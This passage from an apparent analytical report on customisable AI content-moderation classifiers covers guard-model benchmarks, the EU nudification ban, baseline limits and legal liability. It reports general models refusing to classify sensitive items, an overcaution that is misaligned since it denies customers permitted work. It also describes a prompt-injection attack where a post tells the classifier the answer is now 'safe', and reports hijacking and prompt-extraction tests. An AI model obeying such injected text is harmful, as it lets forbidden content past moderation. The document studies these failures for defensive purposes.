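|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 62 to 66 | 5 | 6 |
| WildGuard | 74 to 76 | 57 | 66 |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71 to 72 | 68 | 78 |
| MDJudge 2 | 74 to 76 | 64 | 82 |

Granite Guardian had the best score on the AI Act, 67.9%, but flagging everything would score 66.7% if half of the items are violations, as the paired design implies. Llama Guard 4's figures show that success on platform rules can be a poor predictor of success on regulations. This comparison does not isolate legal reasoning, however, because much of the AI Act's subject matter is outside Llama Guard's taxonomy.

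Li and colleagues later rearranged GuardSet-X into lists of several rules. They trained their LPG model on part of the collection and tested it on the rest. A good score on this test shows that a classifier has learned the collection's rules. A court might still reject the labels, in which case a classifier trained on them would have learned their mistakes.

Platform rules are easier to test than laws because their author can settle disputes about what they mean. When a classifier and a moderator disagree about a spam rule, the platform can choose one reading and write it down. If it does the same with section 130, the policy becomes clearer but may misstate German law, even if laypeople or language models agree on the reading.

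### The same facts in another country

None of these experiments on German criminal law or GuardSet-X tests the same post under different countries' laws. The closest test, *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), consists of 6,149 legal questions rather than posts to moderate. The questions cover contracts, consumer protection, crime, families and work in China, California and Germany. In one case, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. The contract may need a guardian's ratification in China and a legal representative's consent or later approval in Germany, while in California the minor may be able to cancel it.

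Language models wrote the questions. Three more models had to agree on the answers and legal sources, and two people with legal training then reviewed each item. In the main tests, the models answering the questions worked from memory, without the relevant statutes. One task covers a single named country. In another, the model must identify the correct set of conclusions for all three countries, and in a third, it must match conclusions to countries from a list.

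| Accuracy (%) | One country | Complete set | Matching, all three right | Matching, average per country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 62.1 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models often produce the right legal conclusions but attach them to the wrong country. Llama's scores fit that explanation, but GPT-5.6's fit it less well. When GPT-5.6 failed to match all three countries, it usually got none right, whereas swapping two countries' conclusions would normally leave the third correct. Some of its failures, and some of Gemini's, may therefore come from the answer format. Claude scored 86.9%, so the task is feasible for a current model.

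Models cited the right source less reliably than they reached the right conclusion. On questions about one country, Claude's citations had an F1 of 60.6%, and the best model's had 67.9%. A platform that has to tell users which provision they broke can't assume the citations are correct just because the verdicts are. Giving the models retrieved legal texts led to limited improvement on a score that combines verdicts and citations.

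Strong results on one country's law may also be a poor predictor of results on another's. *Place Matters* (2025) makes this point about models' knowledge of local law, and CrossLex supports it for smaller models. Qwen3-8B answered 94.8% of the single-country questions correctly for China and 57.1% for Germany.

A direct test would have one classifier judge the same posts under two countries' laws, given each country's statute and short notes on its case law. Lawyers from each country would label the posts, and the classifier would be scored on paired accuracy. Another version should supply the German rules without mentioning Germany. If the verdicts change, the classifier has been adding information about German law from its training, as it seems to have done with Holocaust denial.

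### A ban that took effect on 2 December 2026

Operators also can't choose when the law changes. On 24 July 2026, the EU published a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), so operators had just over four months to prepare. A separate provision of the ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

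The ban regulates AI systems, so it matters most to services that generate or edit images. It can cover general-purpose image generators that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. The introductory paragraphs (recitals) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list content classification among the possible safeguards.

Suppose an image service had the rule "No sexual images of real people without permission." Jarovsky quotes the new provision in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), and the recitals explain several of its terms. Together they require at least these edits:

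| Part of the rule | What the new policy should say | Pair of test items |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | The rule covers identifiable people, including realistic imitations of their voices | A nude with a known person's face; the same nude with an invented face |
| Sexual images | It covers exposed intimate parts as well as sexual activity, and the policy lists the body parts | A topless woman; the same woman in a bikini |
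| Realism | The depiction of the person must be credible, even if the setting is not | A lifelike nude on the moon; a cartoon nude |
| Editing | It covers edits that expose more or change the sexual activity | Removing clothes from a photograph; brightening an existing nude |
| Permission | Consent must be explicit, informed, specific and freely given | The same image with and without a valid consent record |

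The first item in each of the first four pairs is a violation only if the person has not consented, so the test has to state that they have not. The last pair uses the same image with different consent records. A classifier that receives only the image can't get both verdicts right, so the service has to supply the record. Operators can build this pair from images of adults who have agreed to let the images be used in testing.

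The policy also needs exceptions, such as for some medical uses when a patient cannot consent. Each exception needs its own test items, because models often apply an exception after checking only one of its conditions. The operator should then rerun its older tests to see whether the new text changed verdicts on permitted nudity. It should also test the whole chain, including any first-stage filter that doesn't take the policy as input. According to the recitals, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them, so the tests should include reworded and disguised requests.

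Testing itself can raise legal problems. For child sexual abuse material, the recitals allow for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) where national law provides a defence. An operator needs legal advice before it generates anything for such a test.

The new text is right only for the EU. Britain has separate offences that cover the tools themselves, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police guidance on them in October. A service active in both places needs two policies, a reliable way to choose between them, and a log of which version produced each verdict.

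The EU version may soon need another edit. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Operators therefore have to enforce the ban before they have final guidance on what it means.

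## When a customer's rules conflict with baseline limits

The EU's ban on sexual images made without consent applies to an image service regardless of the service's own policy. Developers and hosting companies also set baseline limits, for example by running a filter that customers can't switch off. A customer's policy can be stricter than these limits without conflict, but it conflicts with them if it allows something they prohibit.

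### Stricter and looser customers

A customer may forbid more than the baseline does. A bank that bans promises about investment returns is stricter than any general list of harms, but it can enforce both sets of rules at once because no baseline requires it to allow such promises.

A customer may also want to permit something that the baseline forbids, often for good reasons. Patients may tell a clinic's chatbot how they have hurt themselves, and the nurses need to read it. A newsroom may ask a model to caption photographs of a massacre. A moderation team may need a death threat translated to decide whether to call the police. General filters are meant to block such material, and a clearer policy won't help these customers if the baseline overrides it.

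A single policy can be looser than the baseline on some points and stricter on others. For example, a clinic might permit descriptions of self-harm but ban patients from advising each other on doses.

### Three designs and their errors

A host can omit the baseline and use one classifier that applies only the customer's policy. This gives the customer full control, but a careless edit can do more damage. If someone deletes the rule on threats by mistake, the classifier will probably start passing threats, with no baseline to catch them.

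A developer can build limits into the classifier so that it flags certain content even if the customer's policy permits it. The customer receives a single verdict and can't easily tell whether its own rule or the developer's limit produced it.

A host can also run a fixed baseline classifier beside the customer's. The baseline classifier never receives the customer's policy, and the software blocks an item if either classifier flags it. For the clinic, the four possible combinations look like this:

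| Baseline classifier | Customer's classifier | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | Allowed | A request for an appointment |
| Passes | Flags | Blocked | One patient advising another on doses |
| Flags | Passes | Blocked | A patient's description of self-harm |
| Flags | Flags | Blocked | A threat to kill a nurse |

Under this rule, a customer can add prohibitions but cannot remove baseline ones. The clinic's permission in the third row has no effect unless the host changes the baseline classifier.

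False alarms add up too. Suppose the baseline classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the customer's classifier wrongly flags 3%, and their errors are independent. Then

combined false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.03) = 3.97%

or about 4%. If the two classifiers made their mistakes on the same messages as far as possible, the combined rate would be 3%. The clinic can reduce its own 3% by rewriting its policy, but it can do nothing about the baseline's 1%. On a service with 100,000 harmless messages a day, the baseline would wrongly flag 1,000 of them.

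An average false-positive rate measured on ordinary messages can also hide the effect on an unusual customer. Suppose 200 of the clinic's 1,000 daily messages describe self-harm and the baseline flags 90% of those. The clinic would lose 180 messages a day from the patients who most need a reply, even if the baseline's developer had correctly measured a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary messages.

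In return, fewer violations get through. If the baseline misses 10% of threats and the customer's classifier misses 20%, only 2% get past both, again assuming independent errors. This benefit disappears for any harm that the customer's policy permits or omits, because only the baseline classifier checks for it. If the policy omits threats, for example, 10% of them get through.

### Harms that no rule covers

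*SingGuard* follows the policy-only design and counts it as an error when the model flags a harm that no active rule covers. It reports how often the model makes this error when the policy changes.

The test has four groups of 500 items. In two groups, the policy contains only irrelevant rules, so "safe" is always the correct answer. The content is harmless in one of these groups and unsafe under the default taxonomy in the other. In the remaining two groups, a newly written rule covers the content. The table gives the share of each group that the models flagged, calculated from the accuracies in *SingGuard*. The SingGuard figures are for its slow mode.

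| Share flagged (%) | Correct answer | Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally safe, no rule covers it | 0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Normally unsafe, no rule covers it | 0 | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| Normally safe, a new rule forbids it | 100 | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| Normally unsafe, a new rule forbids it | 100 | 52.4 | 75.8 |

Both models flagged content that no rule covered about 20 points more often when it would normally be considered unsafe. The policies had the same form for both normally safe and normally unsafe content, so the gap probably comes from what the models had learned to consider harmful. SingGuard enforced new rules far more often than the general model did, but it was no better at allowing familiar harmful content that no rule covered.

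This leftover caution blocks too much for some customers and too little for others. A newsroom that deleted its rule on graphic images could still lose more than a quarter of its war photographs, while a host that relied on this caution to keep such images off its service would let nearly three-quarters through. Language models wrote and checked the rules for this test, so some of the "irrelevant" rules may cover the content, and the true error rate could be somewhat lower.

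The results also show that a classifier can fail to enforce rules stricter than the baseline, even though such rules don't conflict with it. When a new rule forbade content that is normally safe, SingGuard missed 43% of it. This should concern a bank with an unusual rule more than any baseline does.

### Models that refuse to judge

A general model may decline to classify an item at all. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the 3,000 conversation-policy pairs in Zhang and colleagues' SafePyramid, or roughly 240. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 6.1% and GLM-5.1 refused 6.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash refused 0.4% and Grok 4.3 refused 0.2%. Capable models therefore don't have to refuse this work, and the differences probably reflect their developers' choices.

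Specialised training doesn't always prevent refusals. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model refused 4.0% of cases, eight times the larger one's rate. FlexGuard, a guard model that judged one rule at a time, refused 7.0%. GPT-5.5's rate fell to 2.1% when it judged one rule at a time, perhaps because a single rule contained less text that might trigger a refusal.

When a classifier refuses, it gives no verdict, so the customer's software has to decide what to do with the item. If the software blocks the item, the model's own limits override a policy that may have permitted it. If it lets the item through, a user could get a forbidden post past the classifier by adding something that makes the model refuse. A human reviewer can settle the case, but then has to read the material that the classifier was supposed to screen. Refusals should be rarer on ordinary posts than in SafePyramid, where all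 conversations concern sensitive subjects, but a moderation team's queue may look more like SafePyramid.

OpenAI tested the gpt-oss-safeguard models as chatbots, a use it advises against, to see whether they would produce forbidden content. In difficult conversations about sexual content and minors, the larger model avoided unsafe answers 94.5% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model it was trained from. For self-harm instructions, the figures were 83.1% and 91.0%. These scores don't show whether the classifier enforces a baseline, because a model that nearly always declines to write such content may still label it safe under a policy that permits it.

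### Ranking the host's instructions above the customer's

A host can also try to write its baseline into the prompt. The gpt-oss-safeguard models accept system messages, which can come from the host, developer messages from the customer, and user messages from the end user or the content being classified. OpenAI trained the models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, so that hosts and customers could each control the guardrail at their own level. In principle, the host would put its baseline in the system message, the customer would put its policy in the developer message, and one model would enforce both.

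OpenAI tested this ranking with simple secrets. In one test, the user tries to extract the exact text of the system message. In others, a higher-ranking message tells the model to protect a password or not to say a phrase such as "access granted", and the user tries to trick it. The scores below show how well the models resisted. (OpenAI's table repeats the 120b label on the last column for the phrase and password tests, but those figures evidently belong to the 20b model.)

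| Score (%) | gpt-oss-120b | Safeguard 120b | gpt-oss-20b | Safeguard 20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting the system message | 83.2 | 99.3 | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| Hijacking by an injected instruction | 78.0 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 51.2 |
| Phrase protected by system message | 91.2 | 80.7 | 79.3 | 64.2 |
| Password protected by system message | 96.5 | 100 | 94.7 | 93.0 |
| Phrase protected by developer message | 90.9 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 43.9 |
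| Password protected by developer message | 100 | 99.1 | 94.6 | 92.1 |

The larger safeguard model scored below its base model on four of the six tests, and the smaller one did so on all six. The worst result was for phrases that a developer message protects, where the smaller model scored 43.9%, compared with 66.1% for its base model. OpenAI acknowledges the decline and says more research is needed to explain it.

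OpenAI considers the ranking less important for these models because end users shouldn't be talking to them directly, but a classifier still reads text written by strangers. A member of the security forum could post exploit code and add a line saying that the policy has changed and the correct answer is now "safe". In the hijacking test, which is the closest to this attack, the smaller model resisted only about half the time. A classifier might do better on real posts, since guarding a secret phrase is a different task from applying a policy.

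The tests also leave out the conflict that matters most here, between a customer's developer message and a host's system message. Each one sets a user's message against a higher-ranking message instead. A direct test would be easy to build. The system message would ban one category of content and the developer message would permit it. Researchers would then count how often the model flagged that category, and how often it wrongly flagged similar content that both messages allowed. Until someone publishes such results, a host has little reason to rely on a system message alone to enforce its baseline limits.

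### What Microsoft and OpenAI let customers change

Microsoft's Azure cloud hosts OpenAI's models behind filters that grade harmful content as low, medium or high severity. The settings below come from a May 2024 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*.

| Setting | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Available to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | All customers |
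| Default | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | All customers |
| Most lenient | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | All customers |
| No filter | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Approved customers |

In Microsoft's December 2025 documentation, every customer can still change the thresholds but needs approval to turn the filters off, even partially. Only "managed customers" can apply, and it is not currently possible to become one. A clinic without that status can therefore allow medium-severity descriptions of self-harm but cannot apply to allow high-severity ones.

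Some of Microsoft's other detectors are optional. According to a February 2025 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, all customers can turn off the detectors for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules) and for copyrighted text and code. In some situations, however, customers who turn off certain detectors lose the benefit of Microsoft's copyright commitment.

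A looser filter doesn't remove the host's other checks. Microsoft also monitors how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and outputs and how severe it is. Authorised employees may read flagged material. A clinic or newsroom should find out how this applies to its account before it sends confidential text.

The model behind the filter has limits too. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, complained that the service kept refusing requests about booking medical appointments and running a job site. The customer had already chosen the most lenient ordinary setting for violence and self-harm. The cause could be the model's own training, a filter for another category or a fault in the application, and the complaint doesn't establish which. But it illustrates how customers may loosen one layer without knowing which layer is blocking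 them.

OpenAI's free moderation service gives customers more freedom because it only scores content. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, and OpenAI tells customers to use these scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. One of OpenAI's examples is a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. A children's service could block the image and a film archive could show it, and neither would need OpenAI's permission.

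The scores can change even if the customer edits nothing. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that customers may need to recalibrate policies based on its scores. A film archive that blocks every image that scores above 0.95 may block different images after an upgrade.

OpenAI's usage rules apply whatever threshold a customer picks. They prohibit any use of its services to sexualise people under 18, and require developers to make sure their own users comply with the law. Customers can also download the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard and run the model themselves. A licence and a usage policy still apply in that case, but no outside host runs a second filter, so customers who want a baseline classifier have to install one.

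### A separate check for images of child abuse

OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse images on 16 November 2026, with a model card that documents its performance. It can run beside a customer's own classifier, and the customer sends each image to it in a separate request. It classifies images using categories that OpenAI defined, which customers can't change by editing a policy.

A fixed check suits this subject because customers can't safely test their own rules. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that possessing the images is a crime in most places. A platform therefore can't collect a thousand examples to test a new wording. OpenAI trained and evaluated its classifier on restricted data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC),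 the American organisation that receives reports of such material.

Some organisations need to handle these images, including investigators and the moderators who review reports. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation must apply for access to the classifier and have a way to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC. Simply blocking a flagged image would therefore not be enough.

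A customer can't use OpenAI's general moderation service to detect child abuse images, because its category for sexual content involving minors covers only text and OpenAI tells customers never to send it suspected abuse images. For riskier services, OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends several layers, which may include matching against digital fingerprints of known images, classifiers for new images, text signals and blocked web addresses. It also advises human review of the most confident or serious flags. Each added layer produces more false alarms, which makes review more important.

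The new classifier seems to be a clear improvement on OpenAI's previous tool. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images while finding about as many abusive ones. The company also said that a flag was about twice as likely to be correct. This is the same result, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9.

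Results from early users vary with what they counted. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generation models, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The second figure may be lower only because a ban requires more than a correct flag, or because invideo AI also counted less confident flags.

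The classifier detects abuse less reliably for some groups than for others. Rodriguez and colleagues report that its main signal detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. ROOST says that the classifier also performs worse for the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

A customer can't correct this gap by editing a policy, but it can add a second detector, such as the ones from Google and the child-safety organisation Thorn that OpenAI's guidance lists. If the second detector also missed 38.7% of the images in the worst-served group and its errors were independent, the two together would miss about 15%. Detectors trained on similar images would probably share many errors, so the real improvement could be much smaller. Other developers have not published comparable figures, so customers can't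 check how much a second detector would help.

### How much a customer should control

The best argument for customer control is that customers understand their own situation. A clinic knows who reads its messages and why, while a general filter can use only the text. If the filter wrongly blocks a message, patients lose help and the clinic can't correct the error. Customer control also keeps one developer from settling contested questions, such as which war photographs the public may see, for every newspaper that uses its service.

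Defenders of a fixed baseline reply that a host can't trust a claim just because a customer typed it into a policy. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a host grants an exemption to everyone who claims to run a clinic. A share p of the claims are false, each false claim does harm H, and each honest one brings benefit B. The exemption does more good than harm only if

p × H < (1 − p) × B

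If the harm from one false claim is 1,000 times the benefit from an honest one, exemptions do more good than harm only if fewer than one claim in a thousand is false. Anyone can write "we are a clinic", so a host has no reason to expect that much honesty. Checking a medical registration lowers the share of false claims, which is a good reason to grant exemptions by approval rather than through the wording of a policy.

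The calculation also favours customer control when the possible harm is small. If H is only twice B, the exemption is worthwhile as long as fewer than a third of the claims are false. A host that requires approval for swearing or mild violence is probably blocking many honest customers to stop a few false claims that would do little harm.

A second argument for a baseline is that it guards against mistakes. General models often misapply exceptions. A baseline classifier that never reads the customer's policy can't make this mistake, and it keeps working if an employee deletes the wrong line of the policy. It also protects people who had no part in writing the policy, such as a child in an image.

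Supporters of customer control can answer that a fixed classifier also makes mistakes, and that these affect every customer at once. The low detection rate for images of Black children is a serious example. They can add that abusers can download an open model and run it without any baseline, so the baseline mainly restricts honest customers of hosted services. This second argument is somewhat persuasive for text, but a host still has good reason not to let its own servers produce or distribute illegal images.

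The case for a fixed check is therefore strongest for harms that are grave, illegal nearly everywhere and impossible for a customer to test. Child abuse images meet all three conditions. But clinics, newsrooms and moderators have ordinary reasons to handle material involving self-harm, violence and hate speech, so adjustable thresholds with a working approval process suit those subjects better. Microsoft's system comes close, but some customers aren't allowed to apply for approval.

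A host should return the baseline verdict and the verdict under the customer's policy separately, whichever limits it sets. If the clinic receives only the word "blocked", its staff may spend weeks rewriting a policy that already allowed the message. With separate verdicts, they can count the messages that only the baseline blocked, have a nurse check a sample, and use the result to ask for an exemption.

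## Who is accountable when an edited policy fails

Separate verdicts from a baseline classifier and a customer's classifier show which classifier blocked a message. The verdicts don't settle who is responsible when both classifiers let a harmful message through, because several people and companies had a chance to stop it.

### A dose recommended on a parenting forum

Suppose the parenting forum has adopted its rewritten medical rule, which bans posts that tell a particular person to start, stop or change the dose of a medicine. Parents complain that the classifier also removes accounts of their own children's treatment, so the forum's policy manager adds an exception:

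*Exception: parents may state a dose that a doctor prescribed for their own child, as long as they do not recommend it for another child.*

The manager tests three posts that the exception should allow. All three pass, and version 15 of the policy goes live. The next day a member tells another parent, "Our doctor put my son on 10 ml of this, so give your daughter 10 ml too." The post meets the exception's first condition but not its second, so it breaks the rule. The classifier passes it anyway. Another member reports the post, but the forum's reviewer sees the "safe" verdict and a reasoning trace about the doctor's prescription, and leaves the post up. The other parent follows the advice and the girl is hospitalized.

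| | What they controlled | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Policy manager | The wording, the tests and the launch of version 15 | How the classifier treats posts that meet only one condition |
| Developer | The training and the documentation | How often the model misapplies exceptions in general |
| Host | The model version, its settings and perhaps the logs | Whether a recent update had changed any verdicts |
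| Reviewer | Whether the reported post stayed up | That this post recommended a dose for another child |

The policy manager had the cheapest way to prevent the injury. All three test posts met both conditions, so they couldn't reveal whether the classifier checks the second one. Suppose it wrongly allows 20% of posts that meet only the first condition. Twenty different test posts of that kind would expose the problem with a probability of

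1 − 0.8^20 = 98.8%

if the errors are independent. The manager also had reason to expect this mistake, since Zhang and colleagues had found that GPT-5.5 often applied an exception because one phrase fitted it.

The developer couldn't have tested an exception that didn't exist yet, but it could warn customers about the general weakness. OpenAI, for example, published its model's 46.3% exact-match score on several policies. A developer that knew about such a weakness and didn't disclose it would deserve more of the blame.

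The reviewer was the last person who could have stopped the post. But the forum showed the reviewer the verdict and the trace first, which encourages agreement, and a reviewer with a long queue may have had only seconds to decide. Nothing described so far suggests that the host was at fault.

### When Article 25 of the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. According to the website of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The forum is therefore a deployer of the classifier, and the developer is probably its provider.

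A deployer can become a provider under the rules on changed systems, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* reproduces as amended in July 2026. This happens if it:

- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

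All three cases require a high-risk system, and a classifier that moderates an ordinary forum doesn't seem to be one. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can be high-risk. The first covers regulated products and their safety components, which might include a classifier built into a certified medical device. The second covers a list of uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission describes this list as exhaustive, and content moderation is not on it.

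Editing the policy can still make a classifier high-risk. Suppose a school uses one to remove insults from a student message board, then replaces the policy with "Flag signs that a student is cheating" and runs the classifier on messages sent during exams. Monitoring students for prohibited behaviour in tests is listed as a high-risk use. The school seems to have changed the system's purpose without changing the model, and would take on a provider's duties.

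Adding a human reviewer wouldn't change the classification, although it can help show that the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. A company also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. If a delivery company fed a classifier's verdicts on couriers' messages into a second program that decided who keeps working, the two would count as one system under the draft guidelines.

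Who is accountable also depends on how the developer advertised the classifier. Under the draft guidelines, a system presented as suitable for almost anything can count as high-risk from the start, which would leave the developer as its provider. The developer can't avoid this by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its marketing promotes them. OpenAI's documentation page for the model, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, invites customers to bring their own policy but says the model is for safety uses, such as filtering chatbots and labelling online content. A school that used it to catch students cheating would struggle to argue that OpenAI had intended this use.

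Once a customer becomes the provider, the original provider must share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes with that customer. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so the customers who most need a list of failure modes may have no right to it.

These rules don't apply yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the regulation amending the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. The classification guidelines are a draft and won't bind the courts. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, says the EU's AI Office is still preparing guidance on modified systems and on how companies share responsibility.

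### What the forum owes its users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to the forum now, and it concerns the forum's rules more than its software. Article 14 requires online services to explain in their terms how they restrict content, including through algorithms, and to tell users about significant changes. A forum that edits only the text it sends to the classifier may enforce rules its users have never seen. The forum should therefore publish the new exception when it starts using version 15.

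If the forum removes a post, Article 17 normally requires it to give the member a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the facts and the rule behind the decision and disclose any use of automated means. If a classifier reaches the right verdict but cites the wrong rule, the forum can give the member the wrong reason. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to quote the rules behind their verdicts on Bluesky posts, the models sometimes quoted different rules.

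Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about a moderation decision. Qualified staff must supervise how the platform decides complaints, and it can't rely entirely on automation. Small companies are usually exempt from this article, but not from the duties on terms of service and on giving reasons for decisions.

These duties help members whose posts the forum removes more than they help the girl in hospital. Her family receives no statement of reasons, because the forum left the post up. The DSA also generally protects a host from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about. The member's report made the forum aware of the post, but under this rule that matters only if the post was illegal, and bad advice about a dose may not be.

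Platforms must also publish moderation reports that include accuracy rates for their automated systems, and breaches can lead to fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to the newsletter *AI Act High-Risk Deadline*. An average accuracy rate is unlikely to reveal one bad edit. If version 15's exception is relevant to one post in a thousand, misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

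### Product liability from 9 December 2026

To get compensation, the family would probably turn to product liability law. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by their defective products, even if they took every reasonable care. It applies to products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording, "after 9 December", would have left products launched that day outside both the old and new rules. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) proposed the correction, and the Official Journal published it in May 2026.

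The directive takes effect through national laws, and many of them are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists three countries that have finished adopting it (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with drafts. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) reports that Austria published its draft only on 23 October and had sent no bill to parliament after consultation ended on 12 November. Until a country adopts the directive, a family there generally can't use it to sue a private company and would have to rely on existing national law.

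The new directive doesn't automatically cover older classifiers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, so claims about that release would normally fall under the 1985 directive. If someone substantially modifies the classifier after 8 December, the new directive could cover the modified version.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. According to its recitals, financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination don't create liability under it by themselves. The girl's injury qualifies, but a bank customer who loses money on a falsely guaranteed investment and a member whose post the forum wrongly removed would both need another legal basis.

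Software is a product under the directive, even if the customer uses it online, but information is not. The forum member's bad advice is information. The policy is also text, although it controls how the classifier behaves. The family would probably do better to argue that the classifier and its policy together formed a defective system than that the policy alone was a defective product. No court has yet decided this point under the new rules.

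A court judges whether a product is defective by the safety the public is entitled to expect. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm in the recitals' example, the court must also consider any failure to prevent it. That description fits a classifier sold to stop dangerous medical advice much better than one sold to enforce formatting rules. One missed post wouldn't prove a defect, since nobody can reasonably expect a classifier to catch everything. But a warning in the documentation wouldn't excuse the developer, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

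A company becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Unless product safety law sets another test, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. A developer that sells a classifier with an editable policy surely foresees that customers will add exceptions, so version 15 of the policy probably isn't a substantial modification.

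The developer may remain responsible for a customer's edit. Under the directive, a product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" someone else's modification. A claimant could argue that a developer that invites customers to write policies consents to every ordinary edit. The developer could reply that, under the recitals, merely making it technically possible to connect a component is not consent. The claimant's argument seems stronger if the developer advertises custom policies than if it only makes them possible.

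A developer that supplied the classifier as a component has another defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the developer. If the forum had left out the words "as long as they do not recommend it for another child", the developer could argue that the classifier had followed the forum's instructions. That argument fails if the wording was clear and the classifier failed to apply half of it.

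The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a business that builds such software into its own product can be liable for its defects. It isn't clear whether a free model from a commercial company such as OpenAI qualifies for the exclusion. If it does, a customer that builds the model into its product would have no developer to share the liability with.

Under the directive, the family has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. If the family presents a plausible case, a court can order the forum or the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court must presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise. According to the recitals, a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. If several companies are liable, the family can recover the full amount from any of them, and the forum member's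 bad advice doesn't reduce what the companies owe.

### Britain and the United States

The new directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, but CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes that Northern Ireland has to implement it by 9 December 2026. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which implemented the old European directive, covers goods and electricity. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers software supplied online, so the girl's family would probably also sue the forum or the developer for negligence. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care.

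Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 deals with changes more directly than the DSA does. Before a service makes a significant change to its design or operation, it must assess how the change would affect the risk from illegal content. A service that children are likely to use has a similar duty for content that harms children. Adding one exception may not count as significant, but replacing a whole policy probably would. The Act also requires written records of risk assessments, and an investigator could compare those records with the date of an edit.

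In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from most claims that treat them as the publisher of other people's posts. It would probably defeat a claim that the forum should have removed the advice. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith and companies that supply the technical means to restrict it. An American forum therefore has less reason than a European one to fear a lawsuit over a bad exception.

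The protection is weaker if a chatbot writes the harmful advice, because the text may not come from another person. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed in May 2025. The judge distinguished defects in the app from the ideas in its output. A safety classifier that failed to stop a dangerous answer looks more like a defect in the app. However, the ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

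### Contracts and the injured person

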